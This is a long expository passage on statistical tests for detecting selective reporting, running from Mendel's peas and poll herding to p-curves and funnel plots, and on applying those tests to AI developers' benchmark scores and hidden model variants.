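Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property, in 1915. Their model predicted 1 and they reported 1.02 ± 0.10. The modern value is roughly 2, so their result was a fifth of an error bar from the prediction and nearly ten error bars from the correct value. The American physicist Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3, but after he heard of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. The historian Galison speculates that Einstein and de Haas corrected the faults that raised g and left alone the ones that lowered it. Nobody can establish that from the published figures. Blind analysis, which hides the answer until the analysts have finished, would have removed the opportunity to choose corrections by their effect on the result.

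Selective reporting can sometimes be detected by comparing a paper with the researcher's notebook. Robert Millikan published measurements of the electron's charge from oil drops and wrote that they were "not a selected group of drops". His notebook shows that he left out a number of drops, often after calculating the charge. According to Jeng, the equipment had plainly failed for some of these drops, others had failed consistency checks, and a few gave a charge too far from the value Millikan believed in. These reasons range from obviously proper to indefensible, with no clear break between them, and someone who read only the paper could not have told which drops were left out for which reason.

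### Mendel's peas

The most famous use of the lower-tail test concerns Gregor Mendel, whose experiments on garden peas founded genetics. He crossed plants from pure round-seeded and wrinkled-seeded lines and let the offspring self-pollinate. His theory predicts that three quarters of the next generation's seeds should be round, which is 5,493 of the 7,324 he counted. He found 5,474. The standard error is 37, so he missed by half a standard error. For seed colour, he missed by about an eighth of a standard error.

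Neither count is odd by itself. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, tested all the experiments together, and Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, reproduce and recheck his calculation:

| Experiments | Degrees of freedom | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 |
| Two traits at once | 8 | 2.81 |
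| Make-up of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 |
| Three traits at once | 26 | 15.32 |
| Variation between individual plants | 20 | 12.49 |
| Total | 84 | 41.61 |

The total is about half the value expected by chance. Fisher put the probability of a fit this close at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco simulated the experiments a million times and got 2 in 100,000. They concluded that the chi-square approximation is accurate and that Fisher's analysis is sound under its assumptions.

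Another of Fisher's arguments concerns a case where Mendel's expected value was wrong. To find out whether a plant with the dominant trait was a hybrid, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and checked whether any showed the recessive trait. Each offspring of a hybrid has a three-in-four chance of not showing it, so a hybrid would be misclassified as pure with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. Mendel should therefore have counted only about 63% of the plants as hybrids, although two thirds were. In the six experiments on 100 plants each, he counted 399 hybrids out of 600, which is close to the 400 predicted without correcting for misclassification and above the roughly 377 predicted with the correction. The excess over the corrected number is only 1.8 standard errors, which is weak evidence on its own. But careful work or honest luck can explain a close match to a correct prediction more easily than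 a close match to an incorrect one.

Fisher thought the data from most of the experiments had been falsified. He did not accuse Mendel himself, suggesting instead "some assistant who knew too well what was expected". Mendel's defenders have since offered several explanations. Jeng cites Root-Bernstein, who showed that unconscious bias in classifying ambiguous peas could produce the pattern, and Olby, who pointed out that Mendel might have stopped counting once the ratio looked right. Pires and Branco think there are reasonable grounds to assume an unconscious bias and offer a probability model that fits the data without assuming deliberate fraud. According to the lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016), their explanation is that Mendel perhaps did several experiments and reported only those that fitted best.

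Selective reporting could, arithmetically, explain why Mendel's results lie so close to expectation. If he had published the nearer of two results in four experiments out of five and the only result in the rest, the average squared deviation, in standard-error units, would be about 0.49, and the total for 84 comparisons would be close to the 41.6 that Fisher found. Fisher noted that Mendel had left uncounted or unpublished far more material than appears in his paper. But Pires and Branco report that Edwards and Seidenfeld, who separately studied the distribution of the results, both thought someone had adjusted counts rather than withheld them. According to University of Washington teaching slides, Edwards objected that there were too few large deviations.

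Some dispute that Mendel's results are too close to expectation. *Mendel's pea crosses* re-examines his ratios and finds that the chi-square values add up to roughly the expected total. It also argues that two of the experiments may have used the same plants, in which case they are not independent, but it notes that Mendel excluded some small data sets whose ratios deviated from expectation. Even with a complete set of published counts and a p-value of 7 in 100,000, researchers have argued for more than 80 years without settling whether the data are too good, let alone who was responsible. An outsider testing ten benchmark scores should expect an even less conclusive result.

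### Physical constants

Most physical constants have no theoretical value for experimenters to aim at. Jeng reports that Henrion and Fischhoff compared published measurements of several constants and found that they scattered more widely than expected from their error bars. The exception was a ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, which every experimenter knew had to be 1 if all calibrations were correct. The reported values clustered so tightly around 1 that the probability of this happening by chance was only 1 in 200. This result is less striking because Henrion and Fischhoff looked at a number of constants, but it occurred in the case where experimenters knew the answer beforehand.

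An earlier measurement can also serve as the expected value. Henrion and Fischhoff's graph of the speed of light shows results gathering around one value for years and then jumping to another, often many error bars away. The early results might look too close to the consensus of their time, but an outsider who tested them against the modern value would find a huge Q and no sign of selection, because the test can detect selection only toward the expected value it uses.

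Bailey (2018), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and laboratory comparisons. He needed no expected value, because he took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided each difference by the combined error:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(s₁² + s₂²)

If the stated errors were accurate and normally distributed, 4.6% of pairs would differ by more than 2 standard errors. The actual figure was 18% in medicine, 16% in both kinds of physics, and 35% in the laboratory comparisons, where the laboratories had not known the right answer or each other's results. In 12% of the laboratory pairs, the results differed by more than 5 standard errors, which should almost never happen.

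Scientists usually understate their errors, which inflates Q and hides any clustering, so the lower-tail test is cautious in practice. Bailey suspects that expectations also reduce the number of extreme results in physics, because researchers, editors and referees check surprising results more carefully before publication. He found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, while medical results show no such pattern. He attributes the physics pattern to expectations or shared methods and does not claim to separate the two.

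### Election polls

Polls resemble benchmark scores more than pea counts or measurements of physical constants do. Each poll reports a proportion of a known number of people, many firms measure the same thing at nearly the same time, and each firm can see what the others have published. Pollsters call it herding when a firm moves its figure towards the consensus.

Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, checked a model of US presidential elections against the national polls of the last ten days. In a close race, a poll of n people must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.49/√n, or 1.5 points for 1,000 people. The real polls varied much less than the model's simulated ones. He then added a herding step. The firm collects an honest result y, forms a view m of the consensus, and publishes

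(1 − λ) y + λ m

where λ is the strength of the pull. If m is fixed, the variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − λ)², so a pull of 30% halves it. The low variation was no longer implausible once the model included this step, and the fit improved further when Cademartori tied m to the polls of the preceding days. That makes herding a sufficient explanation. It doesn't show that no other would do, and he was using the polls to illustrate a method of model checking rather than to convict pollsters.

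A pull of this kind is easier to detect than choosing the nearer of two runs. With λ at 0.5 and a consensus one standard error from the truth, the average squared distance from the consensus, measured in standard errors, is 0.5, compared with 0.81 for the nearer of two. But a developer that averaged its score with its forecast would be fabricating a result, because no run produced the published number. It would be selecting if it tried several defensible weightings and kept the one that gave the score nearest the forecast.

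Nate Silver, an election forecaster, used a window count just before the 2024 US election. Of 249 polls of the seven swing states, 193 (78%) had the candidates within 2.5 points of each other. Even if every state were exactly tied, sampling error should have left only about 55% that close. He put the odds against so many close polls at 9.5 trillion to one if the polls were independent. As with Q, the test doesn't require the races to have been tied, since a real lead would have made close polls rarer.

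The assumption about the size of the sampling error fails most easily. Pollsters can weight their samples by how people say they voted last time, and many did in 2024. Suppose past voters split evenly between two parties and 90% of each group stay loyal. An unweighted sample has a variance of 0.25 per person. If the pollster weights each group to its true half of the electorate, only the variation within groups remains, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The variance falls to 36% of the textbook figure, almost exactly what publishing whichever of two honest polls was nearer the expected value would give, even though this pollster has selected nothing. People may misremember their votes, and pollsters can also choose weights that move their results towards the consensus, but odds of trillions to one against chance don't rule out good weighting.

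The Indian exit polls of 2024 show a different confusion. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, compare eleven polls that gave the governing alliance an average of 366 seats, 73 more than the 293 it won. The standard deviation of the polls was only 22 seats. Darapaneni et al. divide the average error by this standard deviation and call the result, 3.4, a herding ratio.

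A large common error with a smaller spread means that the polls had something in common. But the firms' published ranges imply a sampling error of about 8 seats each, so a spread of 22 seats represents more than seven times the expected variance. By the lower-tail test, these polls did not agree too closely. All eleven firms could have produced the same ratio without herding if they had missed the same kind of voter. Darapaneni and colleagues mention this possibility, along with shared data from the previous election, and say that only the unpublished raw figures could distinguish the explanations. Converting votes into seats is another likely source of common error.

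### Innocent reasons for close agreement

For AI scores, the most serious innocent explanation for results lying too close to the expected value is a standard error that includes the wrong variation. A developer usually forecasts a score on a fixed benchmark by extrapolating from smaller models on the same questions, so only the variation between repeated runs belongs in s. In the 200-question example, s is then 2.3 points for single runs and 0.8 for averages of eight attempts, not 3.2.

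Too large a standard error can make an honest record look selectively reported. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts the expected values of ten such averages, and an outsider divides each deviation from the forecast by a standard error of 3.2 points. The average square is then 1/16, a typical Q is 0.6, and the p-value is about 1 in 50,000, which makes the record look more suspicious than Mendel's. The simple formula can also understate the standard error when questions come in groups, which makes Q too large for the test to detect anything.

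Shared questions cause trouble in another way when the expected values come from a different set of questions. If ten models take the same 200-question test, an easy draw helps all of them, and their errors go up and down together. Q still averages 10 for perfect forecasts, but it varies more, so very small values become commoner. If half the error variance is common to all ten models, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% will raise a false alarm about 15% of the time. The remedy is to replace the sum of squares with

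Q = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d

where d is the list of differences x − e and Σ is the matrix of their error variances and covariances. The outsider can estimate Σ from question-by-question results, if the developer publishes them. Independent evaluators who rerun a model on the developer's own questions will likewise agree with it more closely than the 3.2-point figure suggests, for reasons that have nothing to do with selection.

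Shared methods are harder to allow for. Two teams that use the same prompt and marking software will make the same mistakes, which brings their results closer to each other, and also to the expected value if that came from the same tools. Standard errors don't account for this, as Bailey found when he tried to explain why neighbouring physics results agree.

Overstated errors and variance-reducing methods can make results lie surprisingly close to the true value, while selection brings them close to the expected value. These explanations can be distinguished when the expected value turns out to be wrong. An outsider might learn, for example, that a developer's forecast relied on a faulty answer key, or that an independent run puts the model five points lower. If the published results still cluster tightly around the forecast, good measurement can't explain this, though shared methods might.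 Mendel's count of 399 and the g-factor of 1.02 are informative because both lie close to expected values that were wrong. Results that cluster tightly around a correct forecast could have either explanation.

### Forecasts of AI benchmark scores

None of the studies of peas, constants and polls tested AI results, so they can't show whether AI scores cluster around developers' expectations. Forecasts made before a model was trained would be the natural data for testing this.

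OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, has the best-known example of a developer forecasting a model's result. The company forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It says it registered the forecasts before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and plotted the forecast and result for one group, where they matched closely. It said that the forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, and that the main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored below the forecast.

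Six groups would give at most six standardised results. Even with perfect forecasts, publishing whichever of two runs was nearer the forecast in all six groups would produce a typical p-value of only about 0.10. Each group has about 25 problems, and OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the success rate rather than the score itself, so the usual formula for a proportion doesn't give the standard error. The close match in the plotted group is good evidence that performance on such problems was predictable, but it is not evidence for or against selection.

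In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta forecast the score of its largest model on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Meta used training computation to predict the probability that the model would assign to correct answers, then used that probability to predict accuracy. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of computation, and Meta reported that it was only slightly too low. The lower-tail test can't show underdispersion from this single result.

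In both cases the public learned of the forecast together with the result. Outsiders have only the developer's word that the forecast came first, and they don't know how many other forecasts it made. A developer can select forecasts as easily as scores. Suppose it runs each evaluation once and reports each score correctly, but publishes only the forecasts that came within one standard error of the score. The average squared difference, in standard errors, is then 0.29, which is lower than if it had reported whichever of two runs was nearer to the forecast. Given enough results, the test would detect this pattern, but it would not show whether the developer had dropped disappointing scores or inaccurate forecasts.

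For outsiders to run the test, a developer would have to publish perhaps twenty forecasts before the evaluations, with the settings and number of attempts for each, and then publish every outcome with a standard error for repeated runs. The forecasts would also have to be accurate. If most of them missed by more than about one standard error, the developer could run each evaluation twice and report the result nearer the forecast, and Q would still look ordinary.

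## Tests for reporting bias in experimental literatures

The lower-tail test needs an expected value for every result. Economists, political scientists and medical researchers mostly share one target, a standardised result beyond 1.96, which makes the p-value smaller than 0.05 and the finding statistically significant. Because they share this target, an outsider can pool thousands of results from different studies, and statisticians have developed several tests for such collections. The simplest tests use only the shape of the distribution. Others also use each study's precision, or an estimate of how often the studies should have found significant results.

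### Counting results on either side of the threshold

*Do Statistical Reporting Standards Affect What Is Published?* (Gerber and Malhotra, 2008) uses a caliper test to detect an excess of results just above the threshold of 1.96. An outsider takes two narrow bands of equal width, one on each side of the threshold, and counts the results in each. If a result is equally likely to fall in either band, the upper count follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. With 16 results in the upper band and 6 in the lower, the p-value is 0.026. In two leading political science journals, Gerber and Malhotra found an imbalance that would occur by chance about once in 32 billion.

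Honest results needn't split equally between the two bands, though, because their distribution can slope at 1.96 even if it can't jump there. Replicability Index's *Caliper Test*, an entry on a research blog, gives near-equal density on both sides as the test's key assumption. If the bands are 0.2 wide and every true effect is three standard errors, 55% of the honest results in the two bands fall in the upper one, and a test on 1,000 such results gives a false alarm more than nine times in ten. If there are no true effects, only 40% fall in the upper band, and a fair amount of selection can go unnoticed. Narrower bands reduce the problem but leave fewer results to count. Elliott and colleagues left caliper tests out of their comparison of methods because the false-alarm rate depends on the true effects.

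An imbalance doesn't show who selected the results. Gerber et al. (2010) extended the work to two narrower literatures and took no position on how much of the imbalance came from editors and reviewers, from researchers' decisions about what to submit, or from how researchers reported their tests.

### The shape of the p-curve

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no true effect. The p-curve, named by Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, shows how often each p-value occurs across many studies. If no study has a true effect, honestly reported p-values are spread evenly and the curve is flat. True effects add small p-values, so the curve starts high and falls. A curve that rises towards 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, suggests that researchers pushed their p-values below it.

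One test for such a rise takes only the significant p-values and combines them by Fisher's method:

F = −2 Σ ln(1 − pᵢ / 0.05)

If the curve is flat, F follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per result. P-values close to 0.05 make F large. For example, p-values of 0.038, 0.041, 0.044, 0.046 and 0.049 give F = 23.4 on 10 degrees of freedom, and the test's own p-value is 0.009.

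Real effects can easily mask this signal. *Detecting p-hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2021) applied Fisher's test to published p-values below 0.15 from six scientific disciplines. The test gave a p-value of 1.000 in all six, presumably because the many tiny p-values from real effects outweighed any near the threshold.

Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich point out that even without selective reporting, one-sided tests can produce a rising curve of p-values if many of the true effects are negative. For example, if a developer tested whether its model leads a rival that is usually ahead, few of the p-values would be small, and p-values would become more common towards 0.05.

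### Monotonicity and upper bounds

Apart from such cases, an honest p-curve never rises and never jumps, and Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich proved this for many common tests and any mixture of true effects. For results that follow the normal model T = H + Z, they found two more restrictions. The curve must flatten as it falls (more exactly, its successive derivatives must alternate in sign), and it has a maximum height at each p-value. For one-sided tests with no negative true effects,

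g(p) = ∫ exp(hz − h²/2) dΠ(h) ≤ exp(z²/2)

where g(p) is the height of the curve and z is the standardised result that corresponds to p. The inequality holds because hz − h²/2 is largest when h = z. At p = 0.05, z is 1.645 and the maximum height is 3.9, compared with 1 for a flat curve. It follows that at most about 4.2% of honest p-values should fall between 0.04 and 0.05, however the true effects are distributed.

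An outsider can test these restrictions by sorting the p-values into bins, finding the closest set of bin shares that satisfies all the restrictions, and measuring the distance to it with a chi-square statistic. Suppose three bins, in order of increasing p-value, contain 120, 80 and 100 results. Only the rise from 80 to 100 violates a restriction. The statistic is the squared rise divided by the variance of the rise, 20²/179, or about 2.2, which isn't significant on one degree of freedom. Three times as many results in the same proportions would give a statistic of 6.7 and a p-value of about 0.01.

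The maximum height matters most when researchers report only their best result. If a researcher runs eight independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist and reports the smallest p-value, the curve is 8(1 − p)⁷. It falls and flattens as a curve without selective reporting would, but its height at 0.05 is 5.6, which exceeds the maximum possible without selective reporting.

### How often the tests detect selection

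Researchers rarely have eight independent analyses, since most reanalyse the same data and get similar answers each time. Elliott and colleagues (2024) simulated several realistic kinds of selection to measure how often the tests detected it. Each simulated collection started with 5,000 p-values, and the tests used only those below 0.15. In the simulations below, there were no true effects, and half the researchers selected their results by choosing which control variables to include in a regression.

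| Test | Researchers search until a result is significant | Researchers report the smallest p-value | Smallest p-value, and journals favour significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjacent bins just below 0.05 | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Jump at 0.05 | 26% | 5% | 95% |
| Curve never rises | 59% | 3% | 8% |
| Upper bounds only | 9% | 3% | over 99% |
| Falling, flattening curve with upper bounds | 70% | 4.5% | over 99% |

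All the tests had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, so the middle column shows no detection beyond false alarms. The widely used comparison of two adjacent bins did poorly even when researchers searched for significance, because it works only if the results pile up in a narrow spike. This happened when researchers tried different standard errors in a time series, which moves p-values only slightly. In that case, the two-bin test detected the search 22% of the time, as often as the best of the other tests.

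Detection rates also depended on what the researchers were choosing. When they searched among instrumental variables (variables that help to isolate a causal effect), the combined test detected selection 95% of the time if they stopped at the first significant result and 14% of the time if they reported the smallest p-value. Selection was easier to detect when researchers had more options.

In the last column, journals were ten times as likely to publish a significant result as an insignificant one. The best tests almost always rejected the hypothesis of honest reporting, but mainly because of the journals' selection. Elliott and colleagues conclude that where the tests have little power to detect selection by researchers, a rejection probably reflects publication bias. An AI developer both runs the evaluations and decides which to publish. That should make its selection easier to detect,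 if it has enough results and uses a sharp cut-off to decide which to withhold.

### The dispute over rounded numbers

Real collections have a rounding problem that the simulations lacked. Elliott and colleagues (2021) reanalysed 49,838 tests from 640 papers in three leading economics journals. In 427 of the tests, the standardised result was exactly 2, just over the threshold. Many of these results probably come from rounding. An estimate printed as 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives 2, but the unrounded ratio could be anything from 1 to 5.

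Four of their six tests rejected honest reporting at the 10% level on the printed numbers. They then used a version of the data in which the original collectors, Brodeur and colleagues, had replaced each printed number with a random value that would round to it. None of the six tests rejected honest reporting on the full collection of these values. The histogram test for a falling curve rejected it in all six scientific disciplines with the printed numbers and in three with the random values.

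Elliott and colleagues note that the heap at 2 could come from imprecise reporting, selection or both. Adding random noise smooths away the heap whatever caused it, so its disappearance doesn't rule out selection. The result can also change each time someone adds the noise. Kranz and Pütz suggested discarding results whose standard errors have too few digits, and Brodeur and colleagues published a reply. Faridani calculates that Kranz and Pütz's rule would discard 36.6% of the economics results he studied.

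### Distance to the nearest honest distribution

Faridani's projection test depends much less on rounding, because it doesn't look for a jump or a spike in particular. It measures how far the published results lie from the closest distribution that honest reporting could have produced. The outsider first describes the published results by a list of averages. Each is the average of a known function, a bell curve multiplied by a polynomial, over all the results. The early functions in the list pick up broad features of the distribution and the later ones pick up finer detail. The outsider then works out what those averages would be for honest results with a true effect of x, for thousands of values of x. Mixing these in different proportions gives, to a close approximation, every honest record. The statistic is

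d = min √( Σⱼ wⱼ² (θⱼ − Σₓ aₓ bₓⱼ)² )

where θⱼ is the published average of function j, bₓⱼ is its honest average for true effect x, and wⱼ is a weight that shrinks for the finest details. The minimum is over the proportions aₓ.

A simple version of the test uses only the first function, the bell curve φ(t). If results are reported honestly, the expected average of φ(t) is at most 0.282, whatever the true effects. For the ten scores that earlier lay suspiciously close to their forecasts, the average is 0.333. The distance above the limit is 0.051, about one and a half times the typical chance variation for ten results. This is suggestive but not significant, whereas the lower-tail chi-square test just reached significance on the same scores (p = 0.046).

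The full test uses 41 functions. Faridani judges the distance by recalculating it on random samples from the collection. He samples whole articles because results within an article may be related. He also recommends centring the calculation on 1.96, where he expects the most selection.

For rounded data, he replaces each standard error with the smallest value that would round to the printed one. This can only enlarge the standardised results, and honestly reported results that are enlarged still look like honestly reported results with more varied true effects. Rounding the estimates can still change the statistic, but by no more than 0.13 times the average of κ⁶, where κ is the rounding unit divided by the standard error. For an estimate of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.50, κ is about 0.2 and the limit is about 0.00001. He excludes results with coarse rounding (κ above 0.5), which removed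 7.1% of the economics data.

Faridani applied the test to 19,155 t-scores from 641 articles published in 25 top economics journals in 2015 and 2018. The articles used four research designs, and the test rejected honest reporting at the 5% level for every design under all four ways of treating rounding. None of seven older tests rejected once he had added random noise to both estimates and standard errors. After subtracting the part that chance could explain, the distances were between 0.0014 and 0.0035. Rounding can't account for the rejections, because the allowance for it was below 0.0001. When Faridani centred the test on zero, it rejected honest reporting only for randomised trials and instrumental-variable studies. He expected this, since there is little reason to select results near zero, but it means that the rejections for the other two designs depend on the choice of centre.

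The other application covered 17,680 outcomes from 5,310 medical trials with at least 100 participants each. The projection test's p-value was 0.99, and none of the other tests gave robust evidence of selection. This shows that the projection test doesn't reject every large collection of real data. It is weaker evidence that medical researchers reported honestly, because the tests can't detect some kinds of selection and can barely detect selection when there is little of it. The trials also came from Cochrane, whose reviewers try to include unpublished results, which would remove some of the selection before testing.

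Faridani then added selective reporting to the medical data. In each simulation he drew 1,500 trials with more than one outcome and kept only the most significant outcome for some of them. Of the eight tests he compared, only the projection test both kept false alarms under control and had a meaningful chance of detecting the selection. He did not include three newer tests by Kudrin, which may also do well.

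Bad standard error calculations by many researchers, or estimates without normal sampling errors, can distort the distribution and lead to a rejection even if no one chose among results. Faridani considers such problems at least as important to find, but a reader who wants to know about selective reporting would still have to rule them out.

### Small studies and large effects

An outsider with the results and their standard errors can check whether imprecise studies report larger effects. Gerber, Green and Nickerson, in *Replication data for: Testing for Publication Bias in Political Science*, point out that selection for significance would produce this pattern because a small study needs a larger effect to reach significance.

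A *funnel plot* shows this pattern by plotting each study's estimate against its standard error. Precise studies cluster near the true effect, and imprecise ones spread evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with statistically insignificant results are missing, one side of the funnel's wide end is empty.

In 1997 Matthias Egger and colleagues proposed a regression that measures the lopsidedness:

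xᵢ / sᵢ = a + b × (1 / sᵢ) + error

Here xᵢ is the estimate and sᵢ its standard error. The slope b estimates the effect in a perfectly precise study. If the estimates don't depend on precision, the intercept a is zero. Suppose a model leads a rival by 1.5, 2, 4.5 and 8 points on four benchmarks, with standard errors of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 points. All four leads look significant. The regression gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 1.8, so the estimated lead on a perfectly precise benchmark is only half a point. If the standard errors are correct, the intercept is about 2.1 standard errors from zero. Four benchmarks are far too few to rely on, but the example shows how several leads that look significant can be consistent with a very small advantage.

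Funnel plots can be asymmetric for many reasons other than selective reporting. Small medical trials often recruit sicker patients, who have more to gain, or deliver the treatment with more care. Researchers who expect a large effect plan smaller studies because they need fewer participants to detect it. Some measures of effect are mathematically linked to their standard errors, which can make the plot asymmetric even if every study is published.

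In AI, the biggest difficulty is that small benchmarks measure different things from large ones. Tests of advanced knowledge tend to be hard, and they tend to have few questions because experts are expensive. A new model may lead by 8 points on one of these and by only 1.5 points on an older test with thousands of easier questions, where the rival already scores close to the maximum. If its leads on two medium-sized benchmarks fell in between, the four leads could match those in the example without any selection. Egger's regression would be more informative if an outsider could compare results on large and small random subsets of the same benchmark, but developers have little reason to report them.

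### Too many successes

A different approach ignores the size of the results and counts how many succeeded. A study's *statistical power* is its chance of finding a significant result, given the true effect. The powers of all the studies add up to the number of significant results one should expect. John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos proposed comparing this with the number observed, in what they called a test for excess significance:

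A = (O − E)² / E + (O − E)² / (n − E)

O is the observed number of successes, E is the expected number, and n is the number of studies. A roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

Suppose a model's real lead over a rival is 6 points on each of ten 200-question benchmarks, with a standard error of 4.6 points for each difference. The chance of a significant lead on any one benchmark is about 26%, so the developer should find two or three significant leads. If it reports seven, the test statistic A is about 10. The binomial distribution is more reliable with so few results and gives a p-value of 0.004.

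But the outsider doesn't know that the real lead is 6 points, and may have only the published scores to estimate it from. If selection has raised the average published lead to 10 points, the estimated power rises to 58%. Seven successes out of ten are then unremarkable, with a p-value of about 0.35, so the test doesn't detect the selection. The test is therefore most useful when power is estimated from other data, such as independent runs of the same models. It can also go wrong if the real lead varies across benchmarks. A lead of 12 points on half the benchmarks and zero on the others still averages 6 points, but the expected number of successes is different.

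### Two studies of machine-learning research

In much machine-learning research, the expected value is the score of an existing method, which the new one has to beat. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics. Of the 82 papers that compared their method's speed with that of a standard numerical solver, 76 (93%) claimed to have beaten the solver, four reported that their method did worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

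A success rate of 93% is hard to interpret by itself. Nobody can calculate the expected number of successes, as the excess-significance test requires, and researchers may work on a method until it beats the standard solver, or choose problems where they expect it to. McGreivy and Hakim therefore checked whether each paper compared the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard solver was efficient for that problem. In 60 of the 76 papers, the comparison failed at least one of these checks.

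They also repeated the comparisons from ten papers with a stronger solver, and the standard method did better in seven. One claimed thousandfold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown. The fair comparisons in the review tended to show smaller gains than the unfair ones.

Weak comparisons can arise without selective reporting. McGreivy and Hakim attribute them partly to machine-learning researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods, a field where even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest. To look for selective reporting more directly, they randomly sampled 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique known to be slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. Only 5 (8%) of the 60 reported the relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 (80%) of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver.

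The way McGreivy and Hakim built the two groups exaggerates this contrast. A paper could enter the group of 76 only if it reported a speed comparison somewhere, whereas the 60 papers had no such condition. Only 7 of the 60 reported relative speed anywhere, and 5 of those 7 (71%) put it in the abstract, which is close to the 80% for the group of 76. Still, authors using a slower technique rarely mention its speed. Some may be hiding a bad result, and others may think that everyone already knows the technique is slower. McGreivy and Hakim say that they have evidence of reporting bias but not proof.

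*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) compares reported accuracy with sample size, much as a funnel plot does. It covers published studies of models that diagnose brain disorders, such as Alzheimer's disease, from scans or speech. A model's accuracy should rise, or at least not fall, as it learns from more patients, but the accuracy reported in these studies falls as the number of patients grows.

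They attribute this to two causes. One is overfitting, which here means that researchers adjust a model while repeatedly checking it against the same test data, so that it comes to fit the quirks of those data. The other is publication bias. In their model, a team with n patients obtains an accuracy of

y = A + αn^β + w

A is the accuracy that models in the field approach with unlimited data. The second term is negative and represents the shortfall from having only n patients. The last term, w, is normally distributed with mean ζ/√n, which represents overfitting, and standard deviation c/√n. The team publishes only if y exceeds a threshold, which is lower for larger studies.

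Selection alone can reverse the trend, as an example with zero overfitting and c = 0.5 shows. With 25 patients, a true accuracy of 70% and a threshold of 75%, the standard deviation is 10 points, and the published studies, which are those that pass the threshold, average about 81%. With 400 patients, a true accuracy of 74% and a threshold of 72%, the standard deviation is 2.5 points and the published average is about 75%. True accuracy has risen by 4 points while published accuracy has fallen by about 6.

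Saidi and colleagues fit this model to the averages and variances of published accuracies to recover the true curve. It worked well on simulated data, where they knew the answer. For real data they compared their estimates of A with later studies that had many more patients:

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later, larger study | Patients and controls in that study |
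|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

Two of the three later results fall inside the interval. The third is well below it, and Saidi and colleagues suggest that the later autism model could be improved. That may be true, but an equally simple explanation is that the correction removed too little of the exaggeration.

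The method also has difficulty separating overfitting from selection, because the exaggeration from overfitting and the spread that makes selection possible both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. To separate them, the fit has to rely on the variance of the published accuracies, the assumption of normal errors, and a threshold that Saidi and colleagues estimate from the lowest published results. The model also treats all the studies in a field as points on one learning curve. If the small studies came from single hospitals with uniform equipment and clear-cut cases, their diagnoses would have been easier, and accuracy would fall as sample size grew even without overfitting or selection.

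### What the tests would need from AI model releases

The economics collection contained 19,155 results, while an AI announcement might contain 20. An outsider could pool many announcements, but results for one model can share errors, for example if the developer evaluated a lucky checkpoint on several related tests. The outsider would therefore have to treat the pooled record as a sample of releases, as Faridani treats his as a sample of articles. The tests based on shape would need hundreds of releases to have much chance of detecting anything but flagrant selection.

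Each result would also need a standard error. If a developer reports only a score, an outsider has to estimate the standard error from the number of questions, which is unreliable when the questions come in groups.

The last obstacle is that AI developers don't all aim at the 1.96 significance threshold, so the outsider has to standardise each result against its own target and pool only results with the same kind of target. For comparisons with a rival, the target would be zero, and a caliper test could compare the number of narrow wins with the number of narrow losses. Suppose the models are equally good, and every developer reruns its evaluation whenever it comes out behind, then publishes the better result. With bands a quarter of a standard error wide and independent errors, the outsider would need about 400 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting this selective reporting. If real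 leads vary, fewer results fall near zero and the outsider needs more comparisons.

An excess of narrow wins can still have an innocent cause. A developer may keep improving its model and release it as soon as it has really overtaken the rival. Small positive leads would then be more common than small negative ones, and a caliper test could wrongly flag that slope as selection. A projection test centred on zero would allow for it, because the distributions it counts as possible under honest reporting include every pattern of real leads.

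## Reporting the best of many private model variants

When a developer scores several candidate models before a release and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be too high. Outsiders never see the other candidates, called hidden variants. Pooled results often can't reveal this selection, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from researchers who watched a leaderboard during private testing. Other researchers have calculated how many hidden variants there could be before selection alone could explain a published lead.

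### Why the highest score is too high

If two variants are equally good and their sampling errors are independent, the higher of their two scores is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average. The higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, and the mean gap is 2/√π, or 1.13, standard errors.

With more variants the bias grows, but slowly, and for 50 variants it is 2.25 standard errors.

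Correlated errors reduce the bias. Luck that raises or lowers every score together gives the developer nothing to choose from, so only the part of the error that differs between variants matters. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, one multiplies the independent figure by √(1 − ρ):

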